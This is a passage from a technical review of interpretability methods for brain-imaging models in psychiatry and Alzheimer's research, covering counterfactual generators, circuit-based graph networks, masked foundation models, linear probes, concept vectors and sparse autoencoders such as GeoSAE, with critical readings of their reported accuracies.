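VA-GAN, one of the methods that Munroe and colleagues describe, trains a generator network to produce a map *M*(*x*) for each patient's scan *x*, such that *x* + *M*(*x*) looks like a healthy brain. A second network learns to distinguish the altered scans from real healthy ones, which pushes the generator to make them realistic. DeFI-GAN warps the scan instead of changing its brightness. Its maps are sparser, but it suits only diseases that mainly shrink tissue. For Alzheimer's disease, maps from such methods have shown the expected changes in the hippocampus, cortex and ventricles.

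VA-GAN improves on a heatmap by showing the reader an anatomical change rather than a score for each voxel. But it needs to know the diagnosis beforehand, and its map describes how the groups differ in the training data rather than how any separate classifier works. If most patients came from one hospital, the generator could make a scan look "healthy" by changing its contrast. The examples in the review concern dementia, age, tumours and stroke. In depression, where patients and controls overlap almost entirely on any one measure, most patients' scans already look healthy, and the smallest sufficient change might be close to nothing.

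Deep structural causal models require researchers to draw a diagram of which variables affect which others. One study of UK Biobank scans specified that age and sex affect brain volume, that age and brain volume affect ventricle volume, and that both volumes affect the image. Neural networks then learned each link. When the researchers set a 49-year-old's age to 80, the model produced a scan with larger ventricles and a smaller brain. Readers can inspect the assumptions about confounds, which is rare in deep learning. For a psychiatric disorder, though, researchers would have to specify how illness, medication and anatomy affect one another before they knew, and nobody can check the generated scan against a real scan of the same person without the illness.

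### A network wired along depression circuits

Chen and colleagues used earlier research to assign regions from a 116-region atlas to five circuits in their model, NH-GCAT: the default mode, frontoparietal, salience, limbic and reward networks. The frontoparietal network supports deliberate control, the salience network responds to important events, and the limbic network handles emotion and memory. NH-GCAT reached 73 percent accuracy for depression at held-out sites.

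The network works in three stages. For each region, it combines the signal over time with the region's functional connectivity, with a learned gate setting how much each contributes. Within each circuit, it assigns every region to one of three levels and merges the regions from the lowest level up into one list of 128 numbers. Finally, an attention layer exchanges information between the five circuits' lists. During training, the program also computes the prediction with this exchange switched off, so that no circuit receives information from the others. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two predictions the causal effect of the interactions between circuits.

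A reader can inspect the level of each region and the attention weights between circuits, but the 128 numbers that describe a circuit are unlabeled, as in any other network. "Causal" refers to an intervention on the model, since nobody altered communication between circuits in a brain.

Chen and colleagues tested the design by adding its parts one at a time, using five-fold cross-validation:

| Version | Accuracy | AUC |
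|---|---|---|
| Generic graph attention network | 67.7% | 0.715 |
| + signal over time | 70.2% | 0.748 |
| + attention between circuits | 72.0% | 0.759 |
| + merging within circuits, 1 level | 69.6% | 0.749 |
| + merging within circuits, 2 levels | 70.8% | 0.754 |
| + merging within circuits, 3 levels (final) | 73.8% | 0.785 |
| + merging within circuits, 4 levels | 72.5% | 0.761 |

The final design beats the generic network by six points, but merging regions within circuits lowered accuracy with one or two levels and raised it by only 1.8 points with three. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that three levels best capture the organisation of depression circuits. The three-level result could equally be the best of four settings on noisy data, since the standard deviations across folds were 1.1 to 2.0 points. The merging stage also introduces the network's two reference tables, which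 Chen and colleagues computed from the training set, so the gain may not come from the circuits at all.

A control with scrambled circuits is missing. Researchers would assign brain regions at random to five groups of the same sizes as the real circuits, then retrain the network. If accuracy did not drop, the network would not need the real circuits.

Chen and colleagues tested one of their explanations by giving the trained network only slow fluctuations in the signal (0.01 to 0.08 Hz), which earlier research links to depression, or only faster ones (0.1 to 0.25 Hz), which researchers usually regard as noise from breathing and other sources. The AUC was 0.742 with the slow signal and 0.679 with the fast one. The slow signal is evidently more useful to the network, but 0.679 is far above chance. Either the fast band carries information about the diagnosis, possibly through differences in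 breathing or movement, or the network got information about the diagnosis from the connectivity tables, if these stayed unfiltered.

The other explanations rest on agreement with earlier beliefs. Six regions differed significantly between patients and controls in the level the network assigned to them, and Chen and colleagues matched each region to a symptom. The main text reports that the network placed the left angular gyrus, part of the default mode network, at the top level more often in patients, while the appendix reports that it did so less often (−0.14). Both connect the result to rumination, so that interpretation doesn't test either result. The researchers also chose the names of the levels, such as "high-level integration", and nothing in training ties a level to the function it is named for.

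The attention weights raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues discarded the weaker connections and rescaled the rest before comparing the groups. The weight from the reward network to the salience network was 0.000 in controls and 1.000 in patients with depression, but the zero may mean only that the connection fell below the cutoff in controls, not that it was absent.

They propose that the strength of the reward network's influence on the default mode network before treatment will predict who responds to therapies aimed at reward and rumination. This could be proved wrong, but testing it requires scans from before and after treatment, which their dataset lacks.

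### Hiding all but one network

Masking parts of the input is a more direct way to test which circuits matter, but ordinary neural networks perform poorly on inputs with large gaps. *Brain-Semantoks* (Gijsen, Schulz and Ritter, 2025) trains a foundation model on inputs with such gaps. The model groups 457 regions into nine brain networks, seven in the cortex plus one each for the cerebellum and the structures below the cortex, and encodes each network's activity in 40-second pieces. During pretraining on 39,139 UK Biobank recordings, one copy of the model receives all the pieces. A second copy receives them with 65 to 85 percent hidden, often by hiding whole brain networks, and learns to match the first copy's output.

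The researchers could therefore hide eight of the nine networks and measure how well a linear classifier did with only the remaining one. This removes 89 percent of the input, slightly more than in training, but the model is far better prepared for missing input than a standard classifier would be. The default mode network was important for autism, and the structures below the cortex were important for depression, as earlier research had suggested. For depression, the cerebellum was more predictive than the default mode network, which has dominated research on the disorder.

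The method could have produced a different ranking, and the result for the cerebellum fits expectations less well than such results usually do, although Gijsen and colleagues cite a recent hypothesis that supports it. The depression sample had only 499 people, so gaps of a few points between networks may be due to chance. The test also measures how much information each network contains by itself, not how the full model combines them. It would give a low score to a network that helps only by cancelling noise in another, and it could give a high score to one whose signal only reflects head movement.

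### Circuits that researchers supply in advance

A model built around five brain circuits can only produce findings about those circuits. Chen and colleagues chose circuits that the literature already linked to depression, so any difference the model found between patients and controls had to involve one of them, even if the network had learned only noise or scanner effects. Agreement with the literature on which circuits are involved therefore does not support the findings. Only the details, such as which connection changes and in which direction, could conflict with theory.

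Good accuracy doesn't confirm that the chosen circuits are the right ones either. When Gijsen and colleagues replaced their cortical networks with a different published grouping, which gave 15 groups in total instead of nine, balanced accuracy averaged over ten tasks fell only from 52.4 to 51.5 percent. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a model can do nearly as well with another division of the brain.

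The alternative is to let the model find the groups. Seyedi, He and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis*, approximate each person's connectivity table *A*ᵢ as

*A*ᵢ ≈ *Ψ* *S*ᵢ *Ψ*ᵀ,

where *Ψ* lists how strongly each region belongs to each community of regions and is the same for everyone. *S*ᵢ is a small table of how that person's communities interact, and the classifier uses only this table. Training adjusts the communities to both reconstruct the connectivity and predict the diagnosis or other label.

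A reader can inspect both tables, and the communities can differ from the textbook networks. But the communities have no names, so someone has to decide whether community 4 is the limbic network or something new. The mixing problem described earlier also applies here, because *Ψ* and *S*ᵢ can change together without changing their product. Requiring the memberships in *Ψ* to be zero or positive rules out many of these alternatives, but not necessarily all.

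### Whether interpretability has cost accuracy

So far there is little sign that interpretable designs reduce accuracy. Whitening left accuracy about the same, NH-GCAT did better than the generic network it started from, and Seyedi and colleagues report that their method beat CNNs and graph networks. Brain-Semantoks, with its weights frozen, had a balanced accuracy of 62.6 percent for depression, 65.1 for autism and 69.3 for schizophrenia, compared with 60.3, 65.1 and 71.6 for a support vector machine on plain connectivity tables. However, Munroe and colleagues warn that forcing a network to store independent factors separately often lowers performance.

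These comparisons somewhat favour the new designs, because developers usually tune their own model more carefully than its rivals. They also leave out the strongest competitor, the pretrained ensembles that Dufumier, Gori and colleagues used to beat standard methods on two of three disorders. For those two, restricting a model to simple, readable weights may well reduce accuracy, and a researcher who wants both accuracy and interpretability would have to find out what the pretrained networks had learned.

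## Reading the internal features of trained networks

To find out what a pretrained network has learned, researchers study its representations of the scans. With BrainIAC, the foundation model described earlier, they freeze the weights, run thousands of scans through the network and record the 768 numbers that each layer passes on. Reading these numbers one at a time is unreliable because an equivalent network could mix them differently, so researchers look for meaningful directions in the space these numbers define.

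### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that researchers train to predict something they already know about each scan, such as the person's sex or the hospital where it was taken. If the probe works on new people, the layer contains information about that variable. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that detecting information does not explain how a network uses it.

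A probe may detect information that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has two activations, *h*₁ for the volume of the hippocampus and *h*₂ for the make of the scanner, and the final layer computes the score 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂. A probe could identify the make of the scanner perfectly, yet changing *h*₂ would never change the diagnosis. This happens in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work showing that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

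A successful probe doesn't show that the network learned the variable either. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, probed eight representations of 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. A probe on a CNN with random weights identified the source dataset with a balanced accuracy of 94 percent, where chance is 6 percent. A probe on BrainIAC reached 84 percent. Random filters evidently preserve enough of the image for a probe to identify the dataset, so a probe result is weak evidence of learning unless the same probe is also run on an untrained network. Rahbar made that comparison on two collections of scans from autism studies and found that pretraining gave no reliable advantage on any clinical target. But the test covered only two pretrained models of one design and may have been too insensitive to detect an advantage.

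Even a variable that a network encodes clearly may be encoded differently for each hospital. Luu and Tuchinov trained probes to recognise the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines, for instance, whether fluid looks dark or bright. With BrainIAC, the probe was 84 percent accurate on new patients from the same dataset, but on datasets left out of training its accuracy averaged 50 percent, about the same as for the untrained CNN. BrainIAC is designed for scans with the skull removed, which 10 of the 17 datasets did not provide. Even on the datasets that did, accuracy was only 55 percent. Two models pretrained on scans of many organs did better, at 72 and 69 percent.

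To explain the failures, they measured the direction in which each dataset's activations shift from one kind of scan to another. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Probes transferred better to datasets whose directions were similar to those of the training datasets. For the difference between men and women, the average cosine between datasets in BrainIAC was 0.13, and a probe trained on nine datasets was 54 percent accurate on the tenth, barely better than guessing. A "sex direction" found in one study may therefore not distinguish men from women in another.

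### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues proposed a way to test use as well as presence in 2018. Researchers collect examples of a concept, train a linear probe to separate them from other examples, and take the probe's weights as the concept activation vector *v*. They then compute

*S* = Σⱼ (∂*s*/∂*h*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ,

which is the rate at which the network's score *s* changes as the activations move in that direction. The usual summary is the share of patients for whom *S* is positive.

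The sensitivity *S* can depend on how the network's hidden units combine the features. In the earlier example, one network stored hippocampal volume as *h*₁ and ventricular volume as *h*₂ and scored 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. A probe for hippocampal volume has weights (1, 0), so *S* = 2. The equivalent network stores the sum and the difference of the two volumes as *h*₁′ and *h*₂′ and scores 0.5*h*₁′ + 1.5*h*₂′. Its probe has weights (0.5, 0.5), so *S* = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The two networks give every patient the same score but have different sensitivities, and a more extreme mixture could reverse the sign of *S*.

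Researchers can avoid this by setting *v* to the average change in the activations that accompanies a one-unit increase in the concept. Haufe's patterns make the same correction for linear classifiers. If hippocampal volume varies independently of ventricular volume, *v* is (1, 0) in one network and (1, 1) in the other, and *S* is 2 in both.

Probes and concept vectors require researchers to name a concept in advance and supply examples of it, so neither method can find a feature of depression that nobody has thought of. This limitation matters more in psychiatry than in other fields.

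### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to look for features without labels for them. It is based on superposition, the hypothesis that a network layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This works if only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two activations but three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A scan with only the second feature, at strength 2, has the representation (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Keeping only the largest value recovers the second feature at its correct strength, although neither activation alone corresponds to it. If the first feature is also active, at strength 1, the representation becomes (0, 1.73), and the dot products are 0, 1.5 and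 −1.5. The first feature now has a value of 0 even though it is active, so the method fails when too many features are active.

An SAE learns such directions from data. For a representation *h*, the encoder computes a value for every entry in a dictionary of features,

*a* = *E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*,

where *E* is a table of weights and *b* and *c* are constants. The top-*k* rule keeps the *k* largest positive values and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code *z*. The decoder then rebuilds the representation as

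*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*,

where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt numbers.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that an ordinary autoencoder forces the data through a narrow middle layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a wide one. For BrainIAC, Nerrise and colleagues used a dictionary of 1,536 features, twice the 768 activations, and *k* = 16, so each scan is represented as a combination of at most 16 of the 1,536 directions. The SAE has about 2.4 million parameters.

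The method became popular through research on language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers, that SAE features have a single meaning more often than a model's own neurons do.

### GeoSAE and Alzheimer's disease

GeoSAE, which Nerrise and colleagues presented in May 2026, is the first reported use of an SAE on a brain MRI foundation model. They ran about 14,500 structural scans through the model, BrainIAC. Of these, 13,218 scans of 1,974 people came from ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease, and the rest came from AIBL, a similar Australian study. Using ADNI scans, they trained one SAE for each of BrainIAC's 12 layers.

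Nearly all the features in an ordinary SAE ended up unused. A feature that is never among the 16 most active receives no gradient, so training cannot improve it. At layer 9, only 23 of the 1,536 features were live, meaning active for at least one scan. Up to 16 of those 23 were active per scan, so the code was hardly sparse.

To revive the others, GeoSAE links each scan to the 15 scans whose representations are most similar and adds a penalty to the loss:

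*λ* Σ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ‖².

The sum runs over linked pairs, and *w*ᵢⱼ is larger for closer pairs. The penalty pushes similar scans towards similar encoder values. Because it applies before the top-*k* rule, it gives every feature a gradient, and 161 features were live at layer 9. However, ADNI has almost seven scans per person, so a scan's neighbours probably include other scans of the same person, or scans from the same make of scanner. The penalty would then preserve similarities related to the person or scanner, along with any related to disease.

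Nerrise and colleagues labelled the features by correlating each with recorded variables: diagnosis, sex, APOE4 (a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease) and five other conditions, including depression. Age affects both the brain and the diagnosis, so they used the partial correlation

*ρ* = (*r*_fv − *r*_fa *r*_va) / √((1 − *r*_fa²)(1 − *r*_va²)),

where f is the feature, v the variable and a age. If a feature correlates at 0.3 with diagnosis and 0.5 with age, and diagnosis correlates at 0.4 with age, then *ρ* is about 0.13. Each feature got the label of the variable with the strongest significant partial correlation. Without the correction, every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis, and none earned an Alzheimer's label.

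They then took the 16 most often active features, of which five were labeled Alzheimer's, six sex and five genetic. A logistic regression used these features to predict which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory or thinking, would go on to develop Alzheimer's disease. The table compares these features with other inputs in five-fold cross-validation.

| Input | Numbers per person | AUC |
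|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 3 | 0.643 |
| Full BrainIAC representation | 768 | 0.687 |
| 16 GeoSAE features chosen at random | 16 | 0.574 |
| Principal components | 16 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary top-*k* SAE | 16 | 0.737 |
| *β*-VAE (an autoencoder with a narrow middle) | 16 | 0.740 |
| GeoSAE, most active features | 16 | 0.746 |
| GeoSAE, Alzheimer's features only | 7 | 0.720 |
| GeoSAE, features for other conditions only | 13 | 0.507 |

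### How much GeoSAE adds to the prediction

The introduction of the same paper gives the full representation an AUC of 0.732 instead of 0.687, and the features 0.749 instead of 0.746. Nerrise and colleagues do not explain the difference for the full representation, which determines whether GeoSAE's advantage is about 0.06 or under 0.02. The 0.687 is probably a result of overfitting, since each fold trains 768 weights on about 740 people. Sixteen principal components of the same 768 numbers reached 0.734, so the representation contains enough information for a higher score. The paper later gives 0.749 as the score after dropping 122 unlabelled features, which would leave 39 features rather than 16.

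GeoSAE's AUC is 0.012 higher than that of principal components. The paper reports a margin of only ±0.002 for GeoSAE's AUC, but that probably describes repeated splits of the same 926 people. With a new sample of this size, the AUC would typically change by about 0.017. Nerrise and colleagues also chose layer 9 because the AUC peaked there, which slightly favours GeoSAE. The gain may be real, but it's too small to justify choosing GeoSAE for its accuracy.

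The prediction may be easier than it sounds. The study used each person's latest available scan, so unless it first excluded scans taken after the diagnosis changed, some of the people it counted as predicted cases already had Alzheimer's disease when scanned. The claim that GeoSAE needs just 2 percent of the representation's dimensions also understates how much of the representation it uses, because each of the 16 features is a weighted sum of all 768 activations.

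GeoSAE's main advantage over principal components is supposed to be interpretability. All 16 top features had labels, but 122 of the 161 live features had none. A feature counts as interpretable if it correlates significantly with a recorded variable, which is a low bar. Among 1,974 people, a correlation that accounts for only 0.2 percent of the variation (0.045) is significant before correction for multiple tests, which raises the threshold somewhat. A "genetic" feature may also reflect disease, since people with APOE4 are more likely to have Alzheimer's and the partial correlation adjusts only for age.

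Nerrise and colleagues used attention rollout to locate the features in the brain. This method multiplies a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final list. For each feature, they averaged the maps of the 50 scans that activated it most. Two features mapped to the hippocampus and its surroundings, a third to deep structures and the ventricles, and a fourth to temporal and parietal areas. They judged this pattern consistent with Braak staging, the order in which Alzheimer's pathology spreads through the brain.

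Standard attention rollout uses only the attention weights, so it gives a scan the same map for every feature. Maps for two features differ only because different scans activate them. The 50 scans for a feature might show where BrainIAC attends in people with advanced dementia without showing what the feature measures. BrainIAC also divides the scan into 216 patches, each roughly three centimetres wide, too coarse to separate the hippocampus from the amygdala next to it.

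### Replication and scanners

The evidence from AIBL is stronger. Nerrise and colleagues applied the SAE to the Australian scans without retraining it. The features that correlated with diagnosis in ADNI, after adjusting for age, tended to do so in AIBL too (*r* = 0.89). A feature that only fitted noise in ADNI would not have done this. They also report a correlation of 0.97 between the features' activation strengths in the two studies, against 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. This is weaker evidence that the features are meaningful, because a feature for scanner noise could be equally strong in both.

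Only 11 people in AIBL progressed from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, too few to test the prediction. The features replicated, but the prediction's AUC of 0.746 has not been checked in people from another study.

Each layer had between 11 and 29 features associated with the scanner's manufacturer, and most such features were in layers 10 to 12. Layer 9, the best for prediction, therefore had at least 11. The labelling adjusts for age but not for scanner, so a feature with an Alzheimer's label could also be associated with the manufacturer. Some features were also associated with taking drugs for Alzheimer's disease, 26 of the 161 with memantine and 17 with donepezil.

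### Whether the features belong to the network

A good reconstruction proves little, because an SAE can also reconstruct the representation of an untrained network well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on representations of 909,873 CT and MRI slices from two pretrained models and, as a control, one with random weights. Depending on its settings, the SAE explained 59 to 92 percent of the variance in the random model's representation, compared with 89 to 94 percent for the trained version of the same model. But features from the random model identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, while the full trained representation reached 0.91.

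They also had a language model describe what each of 100 features responded to, and then had a separate run of the model choose the right description from five. It chose correctly for 70 features from one pretrained model and 83 from the other, compared with 20 expected from guessing. These features mostly captured the type of scan, the angle of the slice and the part of the body, which would be easier to describe than disease, and the dataset contained only normal anatomy.

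GeoSAE explains over 99 percent of the variance in BrainIAC's representation, but that alone doesn't show that its features mean anything. The random selection in the table comes from the trained SAE, so it is no substitute for a control network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues for such controls by comparison with a 2009 experiment. Researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and some voxels seemed to respond when the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Probes, SAEs and causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks.

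A dictionary also depends on how researchers train it. Hu and colleagues report that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and that independent training runs can find different features even when the features together span much the same directions. GeoSAE's own results illustrate the effect of the settings:

| Dictionary size | Features allowed per scan | Weight of the penalty (*λ*) | Live features | AUC |
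|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 16 | 0.1 | 161 | 0.746 |
| 1,536 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 0.722 |
| 1,536 | 32 | 0.1 | 86 | 0.729 |
| 3,072 | 16 | 0.1 | 383 | 0.734 |
| 6,144 | 16 | 0.1 | 1,404 | 0.735 |

The number of live features varies a hundredfold while the AUC hardly changes, so these results don't show whether layer 9 of BrainIAC has 14 features or 1,404. A claim that a particular feature reflects a disorder should at least hold when the SAE is retrained from a new random start and with a different dictionary size. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies and finds that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to judge how effective SAEs are even for language models.

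### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether networks need this kind of decomposition. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons have one main function. Cammarata estimates that this holds for about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model, counting positive and negative activations separately.

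The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an image CNN whose neurons had seemed to mix unrelated things. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported that SAEs found curve detectors in the network's early layers that were not apparent from single neurons. Cammarata attributes the mixing in the late layers to faults in the architecture. After ordinary improvements that kept the model size and training data the same, at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

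Two studies of language models followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron adds the word "John" in response to both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and questions about the fourth Gospel, which explains why it responds to such different inputs. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

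The argument isn't settled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word, though these are a smaller share of the model's total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest.

For brain scans, this work suggests examining the neurons, meaning the hidden units inside each layer, instead of the 768 numbers passed between layers that GeoSAE decomposes. For the reasons given earlier, the neurons are more likely to have a meaning of their own. A standard transformer of BrainIAC's size has 3,072 of them per layer. If they turned out to be interpretable, researchers would not have to choose a dictionary size.

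Naming these features would still be difficult. When the photographs that most activate a neuron all show cars, anyone can see it, but it would be hard to see what distinguishes the fifty scans that most activate a neuron in BrainIAC from other brain scans. A neuron's effect on the output helps explain it in a language model, which can output any word, but a neuron in a diagnostic classifier can only push its single output towards "patient" or "control". Masked models are more promising because their decoders produce a whole scan. Researchers could increase one neuron's activation and look at how the reconstructed brain changes, for instance whether its ventricles grow.

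### Switching features off and on

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers can change the feature and watch the prediction. With an SAE, they encode a scan's representation, choose a new value *t* for feature *j* and compute

*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *z*ⱼ)*D*ⱼ,

where *D*ⱼ is the feature's direction. This leaves everything else in the representation as it was, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The rest of the network then runs on *h*′. If a linear classifier with weights *w* reads the layer directly, the score changes by (*t* − *z*ⱼ) times the product of *w* and *D*ⱼ. Suppose that product is 0.4, the feature's value is 3 and the patient's score is 0.8. Switching the feature off lowers the score by 1.2, to −0.4, and the probability of illness falls from 69 to 40 percent.

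Looking only at the examples that activate a feature most gives weaker evidence of what the feature represents. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work on vision models that recommends supporting labels based on such examples with controlled interventions. Nerrise and colleagues instead removed groups of features from the inputs of the logistic regression. Removing the Alzheimer's features lowered the AUC by only 0.017. They take this as evidence that the features are necessary for the prediction, but such a small drop suggests that other features carry much of the same information. The test also can't show whether BrainIAC's later layers use the features, because it changed nothing inside BrainIAC.

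An intervention that sets a feature to zero may produce a representation unlike that of any real scan, so replacing the feature with its average among controls is often better. Moving the representation the same distance in a random direction shows how much of the effect any disturbance would cause. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, so the effect of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the network reacts. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

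Intervening on a feature can show that a model uses it, but not that the feature reflects the disorder, because a suppressor or a scanner feature would pass the same test. Interventions are still useful for finding shortcuts. For example, if switching off a feature associated with the scanner's manufacturer changes many diagnoses, the classifier depends on that feature.

Deleting such features is unlikely to repair the model. Luu and Tuchinov tried four ways of removing information about the source dataset from eight representations, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved the recognition of MRI sequences in new datasets. One of the methods, LEACE, lowered accuracy with BrainIAC from 50 to 44 percent. The activations for a given sequence differ between datasets, so the directions that identify the dataset also carry information about the sequence. Removing the same number of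 random directions removed much less of that information.

### What carries over to psychiatry

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a brain-scan model to interpret a psychiatric diagnosis. Depression appears in GeoSAE only as a condition that people in an Alzheimer's study might also have. The closest work is Rahbar's probing of autism scans, which did not break the network's representation into features.

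GeoSAE's procedure could equally be run on schizophrenia or depression, but its labels would be harder to validate. Alzheimer's disease has a pathology that doctors can confirm after death and that spreads in a known order, so a feature that follows the diagnosis can be checked against evidence from outside the scan. A feature labeled as related to depression would be checked against a diagnosis based on an interview. The correction would have to cover site, movement and medication as well as age, and like ComBat it would fail if all the patients came from one hospital and all the controls from another.

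Weak effects make labelling even harder. Testing 161 features against eight variables means testing 1,288 correlations. In a study of 500 people, half of them patients, correlations would have to exceed about 0.18, or a Cohen's *d* of 0.37, to pass the strictest correction. Nerrise and colleagues used a more lenient correction, but the known differences in cortical thickness in depression are less than half that size, so most features related to depression would probably end up without a label.

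Unlabelled features could also reflect brain changes that nobody has measured. Such a change may correlate weakly with the diagnosis and with no other recorded variable, in which case GeoSAE would label its feature "non-specific". In the Alzheimer's data, dropping the 122 non-specific features raised the AUC slightly, so most of them were probably noise. In psychiatry, researchers would have to find out which non-specific features are not noise.

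One way to name features without a diagnosis is to record what the brain is responding to. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs directly to fMRI from eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. For each pattern of activity, they collected the photographs that evoked it most strongly and had a language model propose what those photographs shared, such as open mouths or bent knees. On the measured recordings, the SAE patterns matched an average of 104 concepts per person, compared with 20 for principal components. The names came from the photographs, and scans of patients at rest include no comparable record of what the brain is responding to. Scans of patients looking at faces or threatening scenes would include one, but few people with severe depression could sit through 10,000 images.
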